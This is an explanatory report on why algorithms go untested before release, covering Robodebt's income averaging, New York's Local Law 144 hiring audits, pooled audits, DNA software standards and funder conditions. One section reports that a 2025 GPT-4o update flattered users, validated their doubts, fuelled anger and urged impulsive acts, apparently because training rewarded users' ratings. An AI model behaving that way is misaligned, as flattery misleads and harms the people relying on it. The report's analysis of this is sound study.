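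In Holstein and colleagues' survey, about 31% of all respondents said their team had found possible fairness problems, but only 21% reported trying to fix any. The difference roughly indicates how often teams did not act on a finding. It is not a reliable count, because some respondents may have stopped answering between the two questions and some of the suspected problems may not have been real.

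### Robodebt

Between 2015 and late 2019, the Australian government used a simple automated rule to look for welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Known as Robodebt, the scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's annual income evenly over the year. Benefits, however, depended on what people earned in each two-week period. This invented example shows what could go wrong:

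| | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week periods | 13 | 13 |
| Actual earnings per period | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings per period after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid per period | $0 | $500 |

Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. This person earned nothing while claiming, so the full $500 was correct. After averaging, the person appears to have earned $1,000 in each period and been entitled to only $50. Under the rule, this person would have to repay $450 for each of 13 periods, or $5,850, despite owing nothing.

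An expert who reported to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme explained in The Conversation that many people without standard full-time work were unlikely to earn a steady income throughout the year. This was especially true of students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme's use of income averaging was neither accurate nor lawful.

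A test on past cases could have revealed the error before anyone received a demand. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Where those files contained payslips, the department could have compared the real debt with the debt calculated by averaging.

In 2014 Tenille Collins, an assistant director at the Department of Human Services, had reservations about putting the robodebt proposal forward without testing it with policy, legal or outside experts. Jason Ryman, a director, shared these reservations but felt under time pressure to move ahead. Both accounts come from the royal commission's report, as cited in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023). The testing Collins had in mind was consultation, but even that might have exposed the legal problem.

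The department later hired the consultancy PwC to review the scheme, under a contract worth nearly A$1 million. PwC never delivered a final report, according to The New Daily (2023). A PwC witness named West agreed at a hearing that the firm had found "a lot of flaws" and said there was clear evidence that the scheme wouldn't achieve its planned savings. Commissioner Catherine Holmes said that West's evidence "challenges credulity" and suggested that the department had hinted that PwC should bury the report. Her remarks were questions and comments at the hearing, not formal findings of the commission.

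Robodebt fits some of the proposed reasons better than others. The government proposed the scheme as a budget measure, so it stood to gain from the debts, while recipients bore the cost of the errors. Officials were also in a hurry. But the department had no competitor, no vendor was hiding the rule from it, and it had enough money to hire a large consultancy.

The public knows this much only because the commission could demand evidence. According to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the government handed over more than 958,000 documents, and the final report is over 990 pages long. A less thorough inquiry would probably miss a consultant's unfinished report.

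### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, despite some testers' doubts. ChatGPT is not a decision algorithm, but few developers have described so openly how they overrode a warning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model was too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

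| Check before release | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard sets of test questions | Generally good | No test used in the launch decision measured sycophancy |
| A trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update | People may like an answer that is bad for them |
| Experts trying out the model | Some said its behavior "felt" slightly off | Nobody explicitly named sycophancy as the problem |

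OpenAI trusted good numbers over a vague unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial was a poor check because it measured users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used for a new training signal. If people tend to reward flattery, the training will produce more of it, and it will look like an improvement in the trial. Testing the US health-cost algorithm against cost would have had the same weakness.

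OpenAI also noted that each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, and that combining them may have caused the harm. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give experts' impressions more weight, and to block a launch over bad behavior even when the user trial looks good.

This is the company's own account, and it leaves out how many testers had doubts, who made the decision and whether the schedule or a competitor influenced it. It also doesn't report how often testers have doubts about a model that turns out to be fine. If they have doubts about most releases, most of those doubts are false alarms, and ignoring them was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI could check this by recording every doubt before launch and comparing it with what happens afterwards.

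### Money or skills?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that audits are rare in the Global South because nobody demands or funds them. They think a shortage of skills is not the underlying cause, because people will learn to audit once someone pays for it.

Their own work gives this some support. They describe their audits as small projects with modest budgets, but the audits found serious problems. The audit of Robot Laura, the Brazilian hospital warning system, used 2,874 records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 68% of the system's alerts for men were correct, but only 39% of those for women. Eticas also found something to improve in each of its thirteen lighter assessments. The developers had willingly shared their code and data, but those who followed the advice earned no certificate, contract or extra funding.

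The argument also serves its authors' interests. The paper discloses that Eticas has a commercial arm that sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. The paper gives no budgets, so readers can't check how cheap the work was. It also attributes the low cost partly to what Eticas learned from several hundred earlier audits and assessments. A ministry doing its first audit lacks that experience, which is a shortage of capacity in the ordinary sense. The paper also states that most oversight bodies still lack the necessary technical skills.

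In a survey of people who considered themselves part of the algorithm-auditing field, only 37% had ever taken part in an audit. This could mean that the others had the skills and were waiting for work, or that few people in the field had learned how to audit algorithms.

The US hospital data are just as ambiguous. Hospitals with high operating margins tested more, which suggests money matters. Hospitals that developed their own models also tested more, which suggests skills matter, but a rich hospital can also afford to hire developers. Practitioners mention a lack of both resources and skills. One of Holstein and colleagues' interviewees said the team could have tried to use rough demographic data if it had more people. Some of the practitioners in Madaio and colleagues' study had never collected demographic data and didn't know how to start.

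Galdon Clavell and Magaard are probably right that many tests don't happen because nobody asks or pays for them. A lack of skills seems to be a separate obstacle for small organizations, since a rural hospital with a new testing budget would still need someone to run the test. A funder could help separate the two by giving some hospitals money, lending others a trained tester, and comparing how many tests each group completes. Neither explanation fits Robodebt after the PwC review or the GPT-4o update, because in both cases the organization had paid for a check and had people who could do it.

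### The case for testing less

Some tests aren't worth their cost, even to society as a whole. If the flaw in the example would do $1 million of harm instead of $20 million, the test would cost $200,000 and prevent an expected $100,000 of harm. Similarly, an algorithm that only decides which benefits office gets new printers first doesn't need a six-month trial.

Waiting for a test can also delay a useful tool. If the risk scores in the Colorado trial did prevent injuries, some children would be injured during a year's delay who otherwise would not have been.

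Some harms also appear only once a system is in use. About half of the respondents to Holstein and colleagues' survey said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after release, despite user studies. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion after its GPT-4o update. Another month of the same tests would probably not have caught the model's sycophancy, because none of them measured it.

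These are often arguments for testing during use instead of not testing. Suppose the algorithm brings $1.5 million of benefits a month, the test takes two months, and any harm from the flaw would build up evenly over ten months unless someone stopped it:

| Choice | Expected harm | Benefits lost by waiting | Cost of the test | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without testing | $2,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $2,000,000 |
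| Test for two months, then release | $0 | $3,000,000 | $200,000 | $3,200,000 |
| Release and test at the same time | $400,000 | $0 | $200,000 | $600,000 |

Testing before release is the most expensive choice here, but skipping the test still costs over three times as much as running it alongside the release. The order changes if the harm comes quickly and the benefits are small. If all of the harm occurred in the first two months, a test run alongside the release would finish too late to prevent any of it. If the benefits were also only $500,000 a month, testing before release would be the cheapest choice, at $1.2 million.

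The totals also don't show who bears the harm. Releasing an algorithm while still testing it exposes the first people scored, usually without their consent, to a risk that later people avoid. This is easier to defend for a chatbot update that the company can withdraw in a day than for an algorithm that helps decide whether to separate a child from its family.

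## What laws, enforcement and funding conditions have achieved

Companies have little reason to test an algorithm when they bear little of the harm it causes, but a law can give them one. How well this works depends on what test the law requires, who checks it, and what happens after a bad result. The best-studied example is New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of it online, and tell candidates about the tool.

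### The impact ratio

The audit has to report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, this is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women:

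- Men: 50% / 50% = 1.0
- Women: 40% / 50% = 0.8

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can report a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

The ratio is also imprecise with so few applicants. If the tool treated men and women alike, a gap as large as the one above would still appear by chance about 15% of the time. The ratio doesn't measure whether the tool picks suitable people either, since a tool that chose at random from a large pool would have ratios close to 1.0.

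For a tool that gives scores, the audit compares the share of each group above the median score, but employers often use a different cutoff. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median. The women's ratio in the audit would be 1.0, even if the employer interviews only the top 20 people and 16 of them are men. In that case, 4% of the women and 16% of the men get interviews, a ratio of 0.25.

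### Few employers posted an audit

For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. Two employers could use the same product and only one would be covered, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Other employers may use no such tool, or may have posted an audit where the students didn't find it. Outsiders can therefore count only the employers that comply, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

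Employers may also have found it cheaper not to post an audit. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for one that lasts a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. A posted audit with a low ratio could help someone bring such a lawsuit, so the fear of creating evidence, which discourages other tests, also discourages compliance with this law.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organizations, containing 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. The city keeps no central register, so the researchers probably missed some. They recommend making employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool. Requiring employers without an audit to declare that they use no covered tool would go further, because a violation is easier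 to prove when an employer has made a false declaration than when it has said nothing.

### What the published audits contained

Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the impact ratios in the reports they collected were above 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings can both be right because one audit can contain many ratios. An audit that covers two sexes, seven racial groups and all fourteen combinations has 23. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, 61% of such audits would contain at least one low ratio. Some of the low ratios may therefore be due to chance in a small group. None of the low ratios came from comparing all men with all women.

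The quality of the audits is a bigger concern:

| Problem | How common |
|---|---|
| No date of first use, which the law requires | 86% of audits |
| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% of audits |
| No job or position identified | 62% of audits |
| A ratio above 1, which the law's definition rules out | 54% of audits |
| Test data instead of records from real use | 16% of reports |

The law allows test data when there are too few real records. One audit used scores from a random-number generator, which can't reveal anything about the tool. Employers can also rely on data pooled from several companies. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to include results from the same analyses, so a job applicant couldn't tell how any one of them used the tool.

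Missing data can change the result completely. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and the most-selected group has a rate of 50%. The impact ratio is 0.9. Another 50 applicants didn't give their race. If all 50 belonged to the first group, its ratio could be anywhere between these values:

- If the tool rejected all 50: 45 / 150 = 30%, a ratio of 0.6
- If the tool selected all 50: 95 / 150 = 63%, a ratio of 1.27

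When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is an extreme case, since the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing people had the same racial and sex makeup as the other applicants, the figure falls to 28%.

Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of the people with missing data the tool selected. If it selected 25 of the 50 in the example, then in the worst case all 25 people it rejected would belong to the group. The group's selection rate would then be 45 / 125 = 36%, giving a ratio of 0.72 if the other group's rate stayed at 50%. The employer or vendor already has this number, so publishing it would take almost no work.

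### The city's enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, but the state auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They didn't establish that these were violations, and one company may account for several, so the figure is not a count of companies that broke the law.

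The city mostly waited for complaints, and few complaints could reach it. When the auditors called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls were misrouted, so a low number of complaints doesn't show that employers were complying. The department also hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training, written procedures and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

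Enforcement may be getting stronger. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, along with more money, more staff and a research division, and algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees. These steps show more effort but don't yet show that testing has increased. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in 2025.

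The city also requires less of its own agencies when they use AI for other purposes. According to City & State (2026), some of their risk assessments are voluntary, and the city relies on agencies to report which tools they use.

Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues think the question can't be answered with public data, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law did produce 116 audits that outsiders could examine, most of which would probably not have been public otherwise.

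### How a pooled audit hides unfair jobs

An audit that combines several jobs can miss serious disparities in each of them. In this invented example, 100 people from each group apply for each job:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower rate / higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 60 | 30 | 0.50 |
| Office job | 30 | 60 | 0.50 |
| Both jobs together | 90 | 90 | 1.00 |

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found a less extreme version of this in real data. They obtained about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from pymetrics, a company whose algorithms recommended candidates based on how they played online games. The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions:

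| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions together (White applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Impact ratio, all positions together | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |

If applicants from every group had been recommended for those positions at the rate of the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black candidates and 29,320 from Asian candidates would have passed this stage. Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model before using it.

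Bommasani and colleagues recommend testing each position separately, but the city's published example appears to merge all the data. Separate tests need more applicants. The researchers had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 people had reported their race, and a small employer may never have enough applicants to test positions separately.

HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* presents the study as evidence about the audits that most employers rely on. But the data run from 2018 to 2022, before Local Law 144 took effect, and come from one vendor with applicants in many countries. The study shows that pooling can hide adverse impact, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in New York's audits. Adverse impact also isn't proof of illegal discrimination, because an employer may be able to justify its selection method. The researchers had no independent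 measure of how well the applicants would have done the job.

They also found a harm that an audit of a single employer can't detect. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If rejections had been independent, at the average rate of 42% per position, only about 3% would have been rejected for all four. Related algorithms tend to reject the same people, and a person's game results were reused for 330 days.

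Local Law 144 doesn't regulate vendors such as pymetrics, but a lawsuit might establish that they can be held liable. HRD reports that in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in San Francisco is considering whether Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, can be liable under California law for how its algorithms filter candidates.

### Rules outside New York City

Since January 2026, Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required employers to give notice when they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Unlike New York, which requires a test but not a good result, Illinois doesn't require an audit. The ban gives employers a reason to test before someone sues, but they can also skip testing and hope that any discrimination goes unnoticed.

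Other rules differ in what they demand and who checks:

| Rule | Testing | Who checks | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Before sale, then monitoring | Usually the maker, then national authorities | Main duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| White House memo on federal agencies' AI (2025) | Before use, then monitoring | The agency itself | Agencies had until April 2026 to comply |
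| Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024 | Yearly impact assessments | The organization using the AI, then the state attorney general | Postponed from February to June 2026 before anyone had to comply |
| US guidance on bank models (2011) | Review by people who didn't build the model, then monitoring | The bank, then government examiners | Examiners' findings are mostly confidential |
| Federal Trade Commission's case against Rite Aid (2023) | No specific test set in advance | The commission, after the harm | Five-year ban on face recognition |

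The EU's AI Act has the most detailed testing duties, which cover high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and welfare benefits. Makers will have to choose metrics and thresholds before testing, check their data for bias and monitor the system after sale. But most makers of high-risk systems will be able to certify their own compliance, so a weak test may go unnoticed until an authority asks for the documentation. The duties were due to start in August 2026 but have been delayed to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Their effect can't be measured until then.

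The White House memo required US agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to stop using any that didn't meet the minimum requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if following it would increase the overall risk or interfere with critical operations. The agency must publish a summary of its waivers, which outsiders can check, but the officer who grants them works for the agency whose project would be delayed without one.

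The bank guidance addressed that weakness more directly. It called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. Many companies' testers lack that influence. Banks also had more reason to cooperate than most organizations, because a bad credit model can lose the bank money. Since examiners' findings are mostly confidential, outsiders can't tell how much the guidance improved testing, or whether it protected borrowers as well as banks.

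The Rite Aid case shows that a regulator can act without an AI-specific law. The pharmacy chain used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that Rite Aid hadn't tested the system's accuracy before using it, and that employees had followed, searched or wrongly accused customers because of false matches. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a settlement, announced in December 2023, that banned it from using face recognition for security for five years. The settlement came three years after the company stopped using the system, too late to help those customers. Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, so the main remaining benefit would be that other retailers test their systems, but it is unclear whether they do.

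### DNA software that met the standard

A detailed standard doesn't guarantee a good test. US crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to analyze DNA, especially mixtures from several people. The software compares the probability of the evidence if a suspect contributed to the sample with its probability if the suspect didn't. Each laboratory has to run its own tests of the software before using it on cases, partly to find the limits within which it works acceptably, such as the largest number of contributors.

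In two federal cases, courts excluded the software's results because the samples were outside the range the laboratory had tested. In another case, the court counted compliance with published standards, including ASB 018, in favor of admitting the evidence. Compliance with ASB 018 is a good reason to admit evidence only if the standard requires a proper test.

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared five laboratories' public test reports with the standard ASB 018. All five could count as compliant, yet none fully met the standard's goals. The laboratories mainly tested the software and paid less attention to the people using it, although an analyst's estimate of the number of contributors can greatly affect the result. They avoided describing errors as failures and didn't use them to set limits. They also left out details that an outsider would need to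 check their work.

Jin and colleagues blame the wording of the standard. Laboratories must "address" or "consider" some matters, which they can do with little or no testing. Five reports are too few to show how common the problem is, and the study doesn't establish that any DNA result was wrong. But the wording seems fairly simple to fix. Instead of asking laboratories to consider mixtures from several people, a standard could require a minimum number of tests with two, three and four contributors, and forbid using the software on mixtures with more contributors than the largest number that passed.

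### Making evaluation a condition of money

A funder can require a test without a new law. The institution that paid for the Latin American child-welfare system used its influence to get it audited, but there is no sign that it also pushed for the faults to be fixed.

A stronger condition would tie payments to results. A development bank could pay 60% of a grant for building the system, 20% when an independent evaluator publishes the test results, and 20% when the agency has fixed the serious faults or abandoned the system. Abandoning it should earn the same payment as fixing it, or the agency would have a reason to keep using a bad system.

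An organization that spends $1 million or more in US federal grants in a year must get an independent audit and file it with the Federal Audit Clearinghouse. Gerchick and colleagues suggest a similar register for hiring tools. The grant audits cover finances and compliance with the grant's terms, so they show that a government can run such a scheme but not that it would make algorithms safer.

Buyers can use the same approach. Auditors working under Local Law 144 often had trouble getting the data they needed. Buyers can write access to that data into the contract before they pay, when a vendor is most likely to agree. A city that buys software for thousands of staff can probably insist on this, but a rural hospital can't unless it buys jointly with others.

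Conditions set by funders or buyers would not reach a company that builds a tool with its own money for its own use. Like a regulator, a funder or buyer may also accept a weak test because it wants a project to go ahead. There is little direct evidence on how well such conditions work. To test them, a funder with more projects than evaluators could choose at random which projects to evaluate first, then compare how many faults the project teams in each group found and fixed.

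### Objections and replies

An audit can be unreasonably expensive for a small employer. If an audit cost $20,000, an employer that hired five people a year would pay $4,000 per hire. The result would also be nearly worthless, because an audit needs about 390 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 50% and 40%. A vendor with 200 customers could spread the same cost at $100 each and would have far more data. It therefore makes sense to put the main duty to audit on vendors, as long as they report results by type of job instead of pooling them.

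Software can do the arithmetic cheaply, but it can't supply an applicant's race when that information is missing. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes a tool that automates audits under Local Law 144. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for Eticas, which sells audits, but they still list data requirements and data reliability among the problems they met.

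Much better evidence supports the objection that audits become box-ticking. An audit of random numbers could satisfy an employer's lawyer, and five DNA laboratories could meet a standard without achieving its goals. A bad audit can be worse than none if it reassures a judge or a job applicant. But these failures are partly due to how the rules were written. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that Local Law 144's rules largely let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Tighter rules would prevent the worst audits, but they could also discourage auditors from looking for harms that the rules don't mention.

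Auditors also have a reason to please the companies that pay them. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" various standards, even when demographic data were missing for most applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool. This is suspicious but not conclusive, because companies might not have posted failing audits.

Changing who chooses and pays auditors can make their reports more truthful. In an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned pollution auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully than those whom the plants chose and paid themselves, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. Bias in a hiring tool is harder to measure than industrial pollution,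 so the result may not fully apply to hiring audits. New York could still try the same arrangement, with employers paying into a fund and the city assigning the auditors.
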